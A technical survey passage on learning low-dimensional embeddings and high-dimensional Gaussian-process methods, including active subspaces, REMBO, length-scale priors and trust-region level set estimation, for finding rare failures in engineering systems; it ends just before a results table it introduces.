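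Matérn kernels allow isolated bumps, and a rough count shows how many tests it takes to find one. If the norm is bounded, a bump of height $\epsilon$ must have a width of at least order $\epsilon^{1/\nu}$, which leaves about $(1/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}$ places for it, the worst-case rate for smoothness $\nu$. Detecting a bump of that height through noise takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ tests in each place, so the total is of order $(1/\epsilon)^{2+d/\nu}$, which matches the upper bound from the information gain.

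If the score is instead a random draw from the GP, an isolated bump that every test misses is possible but unlikely. The guarantee allows an error with probability $\delta$, and functions with such bumps can be among the cases where it fails. Whether such bumps are also unlikely in a real system depends on how well the kernel describes that system, which may be impossible to determine from the tests.

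## Learned low-dimensional embeddings

Many systems have a large number of inputs but respond to only a few combinations of them. The lift of a wing, for instance, may depend on 50 shape parameters mainly through one weighted sum. If a tester knew the weights, a GP could work with that sum instead of the 50 parameters. An embedding is a map from the original inputs to such a smaller set of variables. Most methods assume that the map is linear, so that

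$$f(x) = g(W^\top x),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $g$ is a function of $r$ variables. Each column of $W$ is a direction in the input space. Moving an input at right angles to all $r$ directions leaves the score unchanged, so $r$ is the effective dimension.

If the tester knows $W$, then $r$ replaces $d$ in the exponents of the earlier bounds. For example, with 100 inputs, $r = 2$ and an accuracy of 0.1, the worst-case order falls from $10^{50}$ tests to 10 for a score whose slope changes at a limited rate ($\beta = 2$). For a GP with a Matérn kernel and $\nu = 2.5$, it falls from $10^{42}$ to about 630. Both comparisons ignore constants and the tests needed to learn $W$.

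### Counting the tests that find a direction

With one direction, the score is $g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights with length 1. Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013), in *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*, study how many tests it takes to learn such a function when the inputs fill a ball of radius 1. One procedure tests the centre and then moves each input in turn by a small step $s$. The differences are

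$$\frac{f(s\,e_i) - f(0)}{s} \approx g'(0)\,w_i,$$

where $e_i$ is a unit step in input $i$. Rescaling the $d$ differences to length 1 removes the factor $g'(0)$, up to its sign, and leaves the weights. More tests along the direction $w$ then determine $g$, as if the system had a single input. With 100 inputs, this takes 101 tests for the direction and perhaps 20 for $g$.

Any method needs at least 100 tests in the worst case. With fewer, some direction is perpendicular to every tested input, and a linear score along that direction is zero in every test.

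The procedure fails if $g$ is flat at the centre, because all the differences are then zero. Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, describe a score that is zero wherever $w \cdot x$ is below one half and rises to 1 beyond it. Only a small cap around $w$ gives a non-zero result. With 100 inputs, a random point on the surface of the ball lies in this cap with probability about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The number of caps that fit on the surface without overlapping grows exponentially with $d$, and a tester has to check them all. Mayer and colleagues prove that without a condition on the slope, even $2^{d-1}$ tests (about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100 inputs) can leave an error of at least the same order as the score itself. *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse of dimensionality* (2019)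 gives a similar negative result for inputs that fill a cube.

This is surprising because there are so few functions to choose from. Mayer and colleagues show that, at a given accuracy, functions with one unknown direction are essentially as easy to describe as functions of a single variable. A short description would identify the right function, but tests that nearly all return zero can't provide that description.

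Most systems presumably lie between these extremes. Fornasier and colleagues measure the difficulty with $\alpha$, the average of the squared slope $g'(w \cdot x)^2$ over random points $x$ on the unit sphere. Their algorithm estimates the gradient at several random points and uses the largest one, and the number of points it needs grows as $1/\alpha^2$. In 100 dimensions, a random point on the sphere has a projection of about 0.1 onto any given direction, so $\alpha$ depends almost entirely on how $g$ behaves near zero. If $g(y) = y^2$, for example, $\alpha$ is $4/d$, or 0.04, and $1/\alpha^2$ is 625. Fornasier and colleagues suggest testing on larger spheres when the slope near the centre is too small.

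Prior knowledge about the weights can save tests. If a few inputs carry most of the weight, the tester can change all inputs at once in random patterns and reconstruct the gradient from perhaps 30 such changes instead of 100. Knowing the signs of the weights also helps. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and no weight is negative, raising all inputs together takes the weighted sum through its entire range, so the tester can search this one line for a steep slope and measure the weights there. Engineers often know these signs. In the braking system, for example, more speed and a longer delay both lengthen the stopping distance.

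When the function varies along several directions, every gradient is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $W$, so a matrix of gradients from many inputs has rank $r$. *Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (Tyagi and Cevher, 2013) uses this low rank to recover the directions with a randomised scheme of polynomial complexity.

### Averaged gradients

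The active subspace method finds $W$ by averaging over the conditions that the system will meet:

$$C = \int \nabla f(x)\, \nabla f(x)^\top p(x)\, dx.$$

The eigenvectors of this $d \times d$ matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the score along its eigenvector. The method keeps the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Users typically choose $r$ where the eigenvalues drop sharply, or make it large enough that the kept eigenvalues add up to some share of the total, such as 98%.

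A linear score shows the method at its best. Let the 100 inputs be independent standard normal variables, and let the system fail when

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100}}{10} \geq 3.$$

The score is standard normal, so the failure probability is 0.00135. Every component of the gradient is 0.1 at every input, so the matrix $C$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is exactly the direction along which the score varies. A single gradient gives this direction, so 101 noise-free tests determine the whole boundary. Keeping only the most important inputs would work badly, because any ten inputs explain just 10% of the variance.

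Noise makes small steps useless in this example. If each test has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the step is 0.1, each slope estimate has an error of about 1.4, while the true slope is 0.1. A linear score allows much larger steps, but a curved one may not.

In *Adaptive active subspace-based metamodeling for high-dimensional reliability analysis*, Kim, Wang and Song (2023) used the same linear problem to show that an embedding must take the scores into account. They gave 100 training points to principal component analysis, diffusion maps and several other methods that compress the inputs without using the scores. Independent inputs have no structure to compress, and the best of these methods gave a failure probability of 0.000082, which is 16 times too low. The active subspace, which does use the scores, gave an accurate estimate.

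A black-box system doesn't return gradients, though. Navaneeth and Chakraborty (2021), in *Surrogate assisted active subspace and active subspace assisted surrogate*, note that estimating gradients at $N$ points by finite differences takes $N(d+1)$ tests, so 50 gradients with 100 input variables take 5,050. They instead fit a sparse polynomial to the tests and differentiate it. The polynomial is too crude to estimate a failure probability, but they argue it is good enough to estimate $C$, which averages over the whole input space. They then fit a more accurate surrogate, partly a GP, to the same tests in the reduced space.

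On a function with 100 inputs, two of which dominate, this method used 1,100 tests and estimated the failure probability at 0.0189, against a reference value of 0.0180. The polynomial by itself gave 0.002 with 1,300 tests. With ten inputs instead of 100, the method used 800 tests, so the number of tests rose slowly with the number of inputs. However, failures were fairly common in these problems, so random sampling with 1,100 tests would have had a typical error of about 22%, compared with the method's 5%.

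Kim and colleagues recompute the active subspace after every test. They project a pool of random inputs into it, keep those whose prediction lies within two standard deviations of the threshold, and test the one furthest from all earlier tests in the reduced space. Each candidate is a complete input, so the tester doesn't have to convert a reduced point back into 100 settings.

For a function with 100 inputs and an effective dimension of four, the method used 147 tests and 147 gradients. On average over 20 runs, its estimate was within 0.15% of a failure probability of 0.0033. AK-MCS, which worked with all the original inputs, underestimated the failure probability of the 50-input version by 98%, even after more than 3,000 tests.

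The comparison counts gradients separately from tests, which matters a lot for a black box. Estimating 147 gradients by finite differences would take 14,700 more tests. Random sampling with that many tests would have a typical error of about 14%, so the method would still do much better, but it would need a hundred times the stated number of tests. Some engineering software can supply gradients with little extra computation, but only by using the model's internal workings.

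The same problem affects the team's most realistic example, a transmission tower in an earthquake with 35 random inputs. They computed gradients by finite differences, so their 86 tests amount to about 3,100 simulations. Their estimate was within 0.7% of the result from 10,000 random simulations, but only about 45 of those simulations failed, which gives that result a typical error of 15%. The match therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate to 0.7%. The benefit of choosing tests adaptively is clearer, because the estimate from 100 random tests was 80% too low.

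### Learning directions from the scores

Partial least squares finds directions without gradients. Its first direction is a sum of the tested inputs, each weighted by how far its score lies above or below the average. It finds later directions by repeating the calculation on the variation that remains. The method is fast and has no local optima, but it searches only for linear trends.

The linear example shows how much a limited number of tests can distort such a direction. After $n$ random tests, each of the 99 irrelevant directions contributes a random error with a variance of about $1/n$. The first direction then captures a share of the score's variance equal to about

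$$\frac{1}{1 + 99/n},$$

which is 50% after 100 tests and 83% after 500.

A surrogate restricted to this direction can only predict the average score at each projected value, and averages are less extreme than individual scores. If the tester counts the inputs whose predicted average reaches 3, the estimated failure probability is about 0.00001 after 100 tests and 0.0005 after 500. Both estimates are below the true value of 0.00135, so an inaccurate embedding of this kind makes a system look safer than it is.

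Kernel dimension reduction can also detect curved relations. It looks for the $W$ that makes the score independent of $x$ once $W^\top x$ is known, using kernels to measure the remaining dependence. Another approach treats the entries of $W$ as additional kernel parameters and fits them by maximum likelihood along with the length-scales, which adds 200 parameters for 100 inputs and two directions. Both methods optimize an objective with many local optima, and kernel dimension reduction can take a long time when $d$ is large.

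A tester can also fit an ordinary GP to all $d$ inputs and differentiate its posterior mean. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so its gradient has an explicit formula and requires no further tests. The tester then averages over these gradients to approximate $C$. The surrogate-assisted active subspace method also includes the GP's uncertainty about the gradient, but that uncertainty is hard to calibrate in high dimensions.

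### Rotating the inputs without dropping any

Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method with application to rare event*, turn the differentiated GP into a loop. If the GP helps to find better directions, those directions should in turn help to fit a better GP. Their algorithm, seqOK-AS, repeats these steps with the same set of tests:

1. Fit a GP with a separate length-scale for each coordinate.
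2. Differentiate its mean, convert the gradients back to the original coordinates, and average their outer products.
3. Use all $d$ eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the new coordinate axes.
4. Express the tested inputs in these coordinates and return to the first step.

The algorithm only rotates the axes and keeps every coordinate. The linear example shows why this can be enough. In the original coordinates, the score varies equally along all 100 axes, so the GP needs 100 similar length-scales. After the right rotation, the score varies along one axis, and the other 99 can have very long length-scales. The GP then behaves almost as if it had a single input, but it can still represent small changes along the other axes.

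The team tested this on quadratic functions and on models of an aerofoil, a wing, HIV infection and an elliptic partial differential equation. They used five tests per input, so a problem with 100 inputs had 500 tests, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average prediction error as a fraction of the range of scores.

| Problem | Inputs | Ordinary GP | One rotation | One rotation, coordinates dropped | Repeated rotation |
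|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, one direction | 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic, one direction | 100 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic, two directions | 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| HIV model | 27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Aerofoil lift | 18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wing lift | 50 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Elliptic equation | 100 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

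Dropping coordinates after the rotation hardly reduced the error, even though the team kept the number of coordinates that gave the lowest error. Breaz and colleagues saw no significant gain from dropping coordinates in their own algorithm either. They suspect it would help with more tests, once the directions are more accurate.

Repeating the rotation helped most on the quadratic function with 100 inputs and one direction. With two directions and the same 500 tests, it barely outperformed an ordinary GP. Repeated rotation usually beat partial least squares on the quadratic functions, but kernel dimension reduction and the likelihood-fitted $W$ did slightly better than it with one direction and better by a larger margin with two. On the four physical and biological models, repeated rotation was among the best methods.

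These results are good evidence for using embeddings when the structure exists. All the problems have one or two directions with eigenvalues at least ten times as large as the next, which favours every method in the comparison. The errors are averaged over ordinary inputs, so they don't measure how accurately any method would locate a failure boundary. The algorithm can get worse for a few rounds when the GP fit finds a poor local optimum, and it has no stopping rule.

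### Random projections and nonlinear maps

Some methods search a random subspace instead of learning $W$. In *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013) introduced REMBO, which draws a random matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns and searches only over inputs of the form $x = Az$. If $m$ is at least $r$, $W^\top A$ almost certainly has full rank, so for any input $x$ there is some $z$ with $W^\top Az = W^\top x$, and $Az$ therefore has the same score as $x$. The team solved optimisation problems with billions of inputs when the effective dimension was low, and tuned 47 settings of an optimisation program.

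But the matching $z$ may correspond to a very unusual input. In the linear example, the score changes by only about 0.1 per unit along a random line through the centre, so the search has to go about 30 units to reach a failure, while typical inputs lie 10 units from the centre and the nearest failure is 3 units away. A random ten-dimensional subspace contains a better direction, which reduces the distance to about 9.5 units. REMBO can therefore find failures, but it tends to miss the most likely ones. It also doesn't map the whole boundary, because without $W$ the tester can't extend the results to inputs outside the subspace.

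Chip designers can accept these limits because their first aim is often to find any failure at all. Their inputs describe small manufacturing variations in an analog circuit. *Machine Learning Techniques for Rare Failure Detection in Analog and Mixed-Signal Verification* describes detecting rare failures in such a space with few expensive simulations as a major challenge. When failures are extremely rare, no realistic number of simulations can map the failure region or measure the failure rate. Designers have therefore combined random embeddings with Bayesian optimisation to find failures quickly. The dissertation also proposes verifying a machine learning model that mimics the circuit. This requires far fewer simulations, but it misses any failure the model doesn't reproduce.

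The tester also has to choose $m$ without knowing $r$. *Increasing the Scope as You Learn* (Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek) notes that leading methods for high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation perform worse as inputs are added, or risk failing altogether. Its method starts in a small subspace and enlarges it during the search. The subspaces are nested, so earlier tests remain usable.

Any linear map fails if the score depends on a nonlinear combination of the inputs. For example, let the score be the squared distance from the centre, $x_1^2 + \dots + x_{100}^2$. With standard normal inputs, all 100 eigenvalues of $C$ equal 4, so no direction can be dropped, even though a single number determines the score. A deep kernel can represent this case. It passes the inputs through a neural network $\phi$ and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs, $k(\phi(x), \phi(x'))$. The user trains the network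 together with the GP. But even a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that reduces 100 inputs to two has more than 5,000 weights. A few hundred tests are not enough to determine most of them, and the network may map a safe input and a failing input to the same point because no test has shown that they differ.

An autoencoder learns a nonlinear map from the inputs alone, by compressing each one and trying to reconstruct it. It can therefore use large numbers of untested inputs, which helps when the inputs have strong internal structure, as image pixels do. It doesn't help when the inputs are independent, for the same reason that principal component analysis failed on the linear score. Pre-trained text embeddings use a map that someone else learned from other data.

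### A failure that the average leaves out

An embedding fitted to typical behaviour can hide the failures that a tester is looking for. Take 100 independent standard normal inputs again, and combine them into

$$u = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_{50}}{\sqrt{50}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_{51} + \dots + x_{100}}{\sqrt{50}}.$$

Suppose the score is

$$f(x) = u + 8\max(0,\ v - 3.5)$$

and the system fails at 5 or above. Along $v$ the score is flat for all but one input in 4,300, and beyond that point it climbs steeply. The true failure probability is about $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and about 99% of it comes from large values of $v$.

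The average squared slope is 1 along $u$ and 0.015 along $v$, so $u$ accounts for 98.5% of the total. A rule that keeps only enough directions to account for 98% therefore discards $v$. A surrogate that uses only $u$ predicts failure when $u$ reaches 5, which gives a failure probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, less than 1/70 of the true value. This calculation assumes that the tester knows these averages exactly. With 500 random tests, there is an 89% chance that none has $v$ above 3.5, in which case the data contain no evidence that $v$ matters.

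Active learning does not correct the mistake. Two inputs with $u = 0$, one with $v = 0$ and the other with $v = 5$, have true scores of 0 and 12, but the embedding maps them to the same point. A GP fitted in the embedded space predicts a score near zero for both, with a very small standard deviation, because it has many tests nearby and does not account for error in the embedding. The acquisition function therefore places new tests near $u = 5$ instead.

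Keeping all the coordinates in the surrogate, as Breaz and colleagues do, gives some protection. A GP that includes $v$ can be uncertain at $v = 5$, far from every test. But if the tests show no change along $v$, the fitted length-scale for $v$ will be too long, and the uncertainty disappears again. The same risk applies to Navaneeth and Chakraborty's argument that a crude surrogate is good enough for finding the directions, since a direction that matters only in the tail doesn't show up in overall trends.

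Kim and colleagues allow for errors in the embedding by adding a noise term that can vary in size across the reduced space. If inputs with similar projections have different scores, the GP treats the difference as noise and widens its predictions. This could completely correct the failure probability for the imperfect direction in the linear example, provided the tester adds up the chance of failure at each projected value. It couldn't correct the map, because the surrogate still couldn't distinguish failing inputs from passing ones at the same projected point. The team, however, uses the wider predictions to choose tests but counts an input as failing only when its predicted mean crosses the threshold. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the noise term wouldn't help unless a test had already reached the steep part.

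A more direct remedy is to average the gradients near the failure boundary instead of over all operating conditions. In this example, the slope near most of the boundary is 1 along $u$ and 8 along $v$, so the leading direction becomes $(u + 8v)/\sqrt{65}$. The system fails where this combination reaches 4.09. One direction is therefore still enough to give the correct failure probability, $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

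But the tester has to find the boundary first. For rare events, Breaz and colleagues search for it in rounds. They run the simulator on a batch of inputs, fit a GP to a smoothed version of the pass-or-fail result, and use repeated rotation to estimate gradients, which they weight increasingly towards the boundary. They use the leading directions to choose the next batch. They estimate the final failure probability from simulator runs, not from the GP, so a poor embedding mostly adds tests as long as the batches reach every important failure region.

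The table shows results averaged over 100 repetitions for a quadratic function with 100 inputs and a failure probability of $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and for a truss with ten inputs and a failure probability of $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$.

| Method | Quadratic: tests | Quadratic: relative error | Truss: tests | Truss: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from an ordinary GP | 1,034 | 56% | 1,969 | 16% |
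| One rotation | 1,036 | 25% | 1,819 | 13% |
| Repeated rotation | 978 | 18% | 1,760 | 14% |
| Polynomial surrogate with learned directions | 1,900 | 27% | 350 | 28% |
| Sampling in stages, no surrogate | 24,000 | 34% | 25,000 | 111% |
| Sampling around the most probable failure point | 2,702 | 9% | 2,665 | 15% |

Repeated rotation used far fewer tests than staged sampling without a surrogate, and the number of tests varied less between runs than with one rotation or none. The classical method of sampling around the most probable failure point was twice as accurate on the quadratic function, with less than three times as many tests. The team chose the batch size and the number of initial tests by trial and error, and the table doesn't include the tests used for that tuning.

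On a steel plate with 869 inputs, the method took about 3,300 tests, and its estimates varied by 9% between runs. Staged sampling took 14,000 tests, and its estimates varied by 68%. Nobody knows the true failure probability for this version of the plate, so the small variation shows that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate. The team's estimates are around $4 \times 10^{-8}$, whereas earlier studies of the same problem reported about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which the team could not reproduce.

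All the rare-event problems with a known answer had a single main failure region. The method could still go wrong on the example with $u$ and $v$. The first batch of 100 inputs would probably contain none on the steep part, and later batches would move towards large $u$ while leaving $v$ distributed as before. After ten batches, the chance that any input had landed on the steep part would be only about 21%. Breaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method hardly explores the discarded directions and may underestimate the failure probability when there are several failure regions. They also have not tested it on problems with an effective dimension of five or more.

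One safeguard is to spread a few of the tests well beyond normal operating conditions. If the tester triples the standard deviation of every input, about 12% of random tests have $v$ above 3.5, and 25 tests have a 96% chance of including at least one such test. This works here because the steep part extends outwards without limit. A small, isolated failure region in a discarded direction would be just as hard to find as before.

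## Searching all dimensions at once

An embedding can discard the input that causes a failure. A GP that keeps all the original inputs avoids this, but with ordinary settings it learns very little from its tests when a system has more than about 20 inputs. Most research on this problem comes from Bayesian optimisation, where the goal is to find a function's highest or lowest value. Since 2024, researchers in that field have reported good results with simple models on problems with thousands of inputs. Researchers who map failure boundaries have adopted some of the same techniques, with more mixed results.

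### Why tests stop being informative

Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1. For two random points, the squared difference in one coordinate averages 1/6, so with $d$ inputs the expected squared distance between them is $d/6$. At that distance, the squared exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$ gives a correlation of $\exp(-d/(12\ell^2))$.

| Inputs | Expected squared distance | Correlation, $\ell = 0.5$ | Correlation, $\ell = \sqrt{d}/2$ |
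|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 16.7 | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 167 | $2 \times 10^{-145}$ | 0.72 |

With 100 inputs and a length-scale of 0.5, a test therefore gives almost no information about the score at a typical untested point. Running more tests barely helps, because even the closest of 1,000 random tests usually has a correlation of only about one billionth with that point. The GP predicts the prior mean with the full prior standard deviation everywhere except right beside a test.

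*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured this effect using information gain. With a length-scale of 0.5 and 18 inputs, the GP needed about 3,000 tests before its information gain visibly differed from that of a model that treats all scores as independent. With 24 inputs, 5,000 tests weren't enough.

They address this by letting the length-scale grow with $\sqrt{d}$, as in the last column of the table, where it is 5 for 100 inputs. They put a prior distribution on each length-scale, with a most likely value of 0.5 for six inputs and about 2 for 100. At the most likely value, two random points have a correlation of about 0.14 regardless of the number of inputs. The test results can then shorten the length-scales of the inputs that matter most.

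This one change made a standard GP competitive with methods designed for many inputs. In tests on five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 inputs, it gave the best results on three of the five, including the largest, in which the inputs control a simulated humanoid robot.

Using longer length-scales means assuming that the score is simple. With 100 inputs and a length-scale of 5, the scores before and after moving one input across its whole range still have a correlation of 0.98. Under the GP's prior, such a move typically changes the score by only about a fifth of the score's overall standard deviation. This assumption is sensible if 100 inputs each contribute a little, but not if one faulty sensor can cause a failure by itself.

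Differences between the length-scales can also help. *Lengthscale-informed sparse grids for kernel methods in high dimensions* (2025) proves that variation in how sensitive the score is to each input can be enough to keep errors from growing badly with dimension, even if every input is kept.

### Fitting that fails silently

Software usually estimates length-scales by starting from an initial guess and following the gradient of the likelihood. *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fails when the initial length-scales are too short. All correlations between tests are then practically zero, and lengthening the length-scales slightly barely changes them. The gradient falls below the computer's rounding error, so the length-scales stay where they started.

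They fitted GPs to 500 random tests of two functions. When fitting started from a length-scale of 0.69, the default in two popular software libraries, it failed at 200 inputs with a squared exponential kernel and at 600 with a Matérn kernel, whose correlations fall more slowly with distance. The failed fits predicted about as badly as always guessing the average. Starting from $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, prevented the failure at every dimension they tried, up to 600.

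*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) shows that the same problem arises one step later, when the software searches for the input with the highest acquisition value. Far from all tests, the GP's predictions are constant, so the acquisition function is flat. The search then ends at its random starting point, and the method becomes random sampling. Many optimisation programs avoid this by also starting searches from slightly altered copies of the best inputs found so far, typically changing about 20 coordinates. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that with around 1,000 inputs, good optimisation results come from this local search and not from an accurate surrogate.

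Even a successful fit may reveal little about the true length-scale. In one experiment, the function had 50 inputs and a length-scale of 1, while the prior favoured 1/3. After 1,000 random tests, the estimate was still 1/3. In high dimensions, then, the user's assumption about the length-scale may determine whether the GP's predictions allow for a failure between tests.

Longer length-scales also don't help when the function varies quickly. Papenmeier and colleagues drew a function of two inputs from a GP with a length-scale of 0.025 and gave the optimiser the correct kernel. The optimiser kept testing near good early results and failed to find the highest point within 100 tests.

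### A linear model that keeps up

*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case of a smooth model. It replaces the usual kernel with a linear one, which makes the GP equivalent to linear regression with uncertainty about the weights.

An ordinary linear model performs badly because its predictions and its uncertainty both increase towards the edges of the input space. The optimiser therefore tests only points on the edge, and often only corners. Doumont and colleagues prevent this by mapping each rescaled input $z$ onto a sphere with one more dimension:

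$$P(z) = \frac{1}{\|z\|^2 + 1}\big(2z_1, \dots, 2z_d,\ \|z\|^2 - 1\big).$$

All points on the sphere are equally far from its centre, so moving outwards can no longer raise the model's prediction. Most random inputs already lie close to the sphere after rescaling, so the map hardly changes them, and the model remains nearly linear.

This model matched the best existing methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, using 1,000 tests per problem. Adding polynomial terms up to the fifth order made almost no difference. On molecular design problems with 20,000 tests, it beat a GP method that needs approximations to handle so much data.

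Doumont and colleagues then tested how well the models predict. They fitted each one to 400 evenly spread tests and predicted 100 others. On most problems, the linear model had larger errors than a GP with a squared exponential kernel. But when they fitted the models to tests from an optimisation run and predicted the next 100, the two were about equally accurate. A likely reason is that an optimiser's tests are concentrated in a small area, where even a complicated function is roughly linear.

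### Why one optimum is easier to find than a boundary

An optimiser can use a model that is wrong almost everywhere, as long as the model correctly shows which direction improves on the best result so far, but a map of the failure boundary is judged on the whole input space, including places where the linear model predicted poorly.

Rules for choosing tests also differ in how they respond to an uninformative GP. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement then selects a point close to the best one so far. If the best result is two standard deviations above the prior mean, the next test must have a correlation of at least 0.75 with it. In 100 dimensions with a length-scale of 0.5, the next point can be at most 0.38 away, while random points are about 4 apart. The optimiser is therefore searching locally, which can still make progress.

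The straddle rule does the opposite. Suppose the prior mean equals the threshold. A candidate whose correlation with the nearest test is $\rho$ then has the value

$$\beta s\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \rho\,|y - h|,$$

where $y$ is the result of that test and $s$ the prior standard deviation. This is largest at $\rho = 0$, so the rule prefers inputs far from every test. In 100 dimensions that describes nearly the whole space, and the choice is effectively random.

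Some optimisation benchmarks are also easier than their number of inputs suggests. Papenmeier and colleagues examined Mopta08, a car design problem with 124 inputs, and Lasso-DNA, a statistical fitting problem with 180. In the best solutions, about 93 of Mopta08's inputs and 111 of Lasso-DNA's usually sat at the limits of their ranges, and changing them did little harm. That left only about 31 inputs in Mopta08 and 69 in Lasso-DNA that needed careful tuning.

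When an input's best value lies at its limit, an optimiser can leave it there and search over the others. Someone mapping a failure boundary still has to vary that input, because even if the score rises steadily with it, the boundary may cross its range anywhere. Results on these benchmarks are therefore little help in estimating how many tests a map would take.

### A neural network as the surrogate

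*High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced HLSE, the earliest method aimed specifically at level sets with many inputs. HLSE uses a neural network instead of a GP and estimates the network's uncertainty with dropout, which switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction. Repeated predictions for the same input therefore vary, and HLSE uses their spread as the estimate of uncertainty.

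If a share $p$ of the predictions lies above the threshold, HLSE's acquisition value reduces to

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest where half the predictions are failures. Choosing tests by entropy got stuck with a GP in Bryan and colleagues' experiments. HLSE is less likely to get stuck because it chooses from a finite set of candidates, which lie far apart when there are many inputs. It also picks tests in batches of ten per input variable.

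Ha and colleagues tried HLSE on problems with 10 to 33 inputs. For an alloy of 16 elements, it reached an F1 score of 90% within 300 tests, compared with about 65% to 80% for the GP methods. HLSE also did better on three ten-input test functions and at predicting where a model of software performance makes large errors. Ha and colleagues suggest using a neural network above ten inputs and a GP below that.

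These comparisons have weaknesses. Ha and colleagues repeated the practical experiments only three times and ran them before the work on length-scales, so the GPs may have been poorly fitted. HLSE is also slow. Its search for a new network design before each batch takes one to four hours, and a whole experiment took 5 to 16 hours.

### Trust regions on the failure boundary

Ngo and colleagues returned to GPs in 2026 with trust-region level set estimation (TRLSE). Each trust region is a box in which the method fits a separate local GP and searches for useful tests. TRLSE keeps a set of these boxes, usually about 50, and moves them towards the failure boundary, whereas in optimisation a trust region surrounds the best result so far.

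Each box starts around a random test. With many inputs, its sides are about half as long as the full range of each input. TRLSE then repeats these steps:

1. Move the centre of each box to the point inside it where the local GP's mean is closest to the threshold.
2. Enlarge the box if the threshold lies near the middle of the scores that the local GP considers plausible there, and shrink it otherwise. The box extends further along inputs with long length-scales.
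3. Refit the local GP to the tests in and just around the box.
4. Discard any box that has shrunk below half its starting volume. Use a global GP, fitted to all tests, to find the input outside the boxes with the highest straddle value. Run a test there and place a new box around it.
5. Find the highest straddle value inside each box, using its local GP, and run the test with the highest value overall.

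The rule for growth uses the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ of $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ in the box. It computes

$$p = \Phi\left(\beta\,\frac{|l + u - 2h|}{u - l}\right)$$

and multiplies the volume by $2/(1 + e^{8p - 6})$, up to a maximum size. Suppose that in the braking example, a local GP considers stopping distances from 40 to 64 metres plausible in one box. The threshold of 50 is near the middle, so with $\beta = 1.96$ the volume grows by 45%. In another box, the plausible distances run from 48 to 72 metres, and the volume shrinks to 34%. If that box still has its starting size, TRLSE discards it, even though part of the boundary may run through it.

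With many inputs, this rule hardly changes the side lengths of a box, so it mainly determines which boxes to keep. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest possible increase in volume, a factor of 1.76, lengthens each side by only 0.06%, and halving the volume shortens each side by only 0.07%.

At the end, the local GPs classify the inputs inside the boxes and the global GP classifies everything else. In 100 dimensions, 50 boxes of the starting size fill less than $10^{-28}$ of the space. Unless the boxes grow a great deal, the global GP classifies practically every input, and the boxes help mostly by improving the choice of tests for it.

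### A guarantee for everything outside the boxes

Ngo and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs outside the trust regions. It assumes that the score is a random draw from a known GP. Let $N$ be the number of tests that the global rule has chosen, and let $\kappa$ be the share of the highest possible acquisition value that the search for a candidate always reaches. If the latest global test has an acquisition value no higher than the average so far, each input outside the boxes has a label that is correct to within

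$$\epsilon \leq \frac{\beta}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{C\gamma_N}{N}}$$

with probability at least $\Phi(\beta)$, where $C$ depends only on the noise, as in the earlier guarantees. For $\beta = 1.96$ the probability is 97.5%, and it applies to each input separately.

The factor $\kappa$ makes the theorem more realistic than most, since nobody can search a 1,000-dimensional space perfectly. But the bound is still far above a practical number of tests. For a linear score with 100 inputs in a ball of radius 1 and noise of 0.1, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 95,000 global tests if the search is perfect, and about 430,000 if $\kappa$ is one half.

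The local tests, which may be most of the total, don't count towards $N$. Ngo and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for all tests together, given an unproven assumption about the global acquisition values at locally chosen inputs. TRLSE runs a global test only when it discards a box, and the proof that boxes get replaced applies only to boxes that stay clearly on one side of the threshold. If every box settled on the boundary, $N$ would stop growing and the bound would no longer improve.

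Leaving out the inside of the boxes matters little for overall accuracy, because the boxes fill so little space. It matters more to someone who wants the exact position of the boundary, since TRLSE searches for it most closely inside them.

### Results from 10 to 1,000 inputs

Ngo and colleagues compared TRLSE with random testing, the plain straddle rule and HLSE on eight problems, with ten repetitions each. All the GPs used length-scale priors like those of Hvarfner and colleagues. The table shows which method had the best final F1 score on each problem, along with average running times in minutes. The number in each problem's name is its number of inputs.

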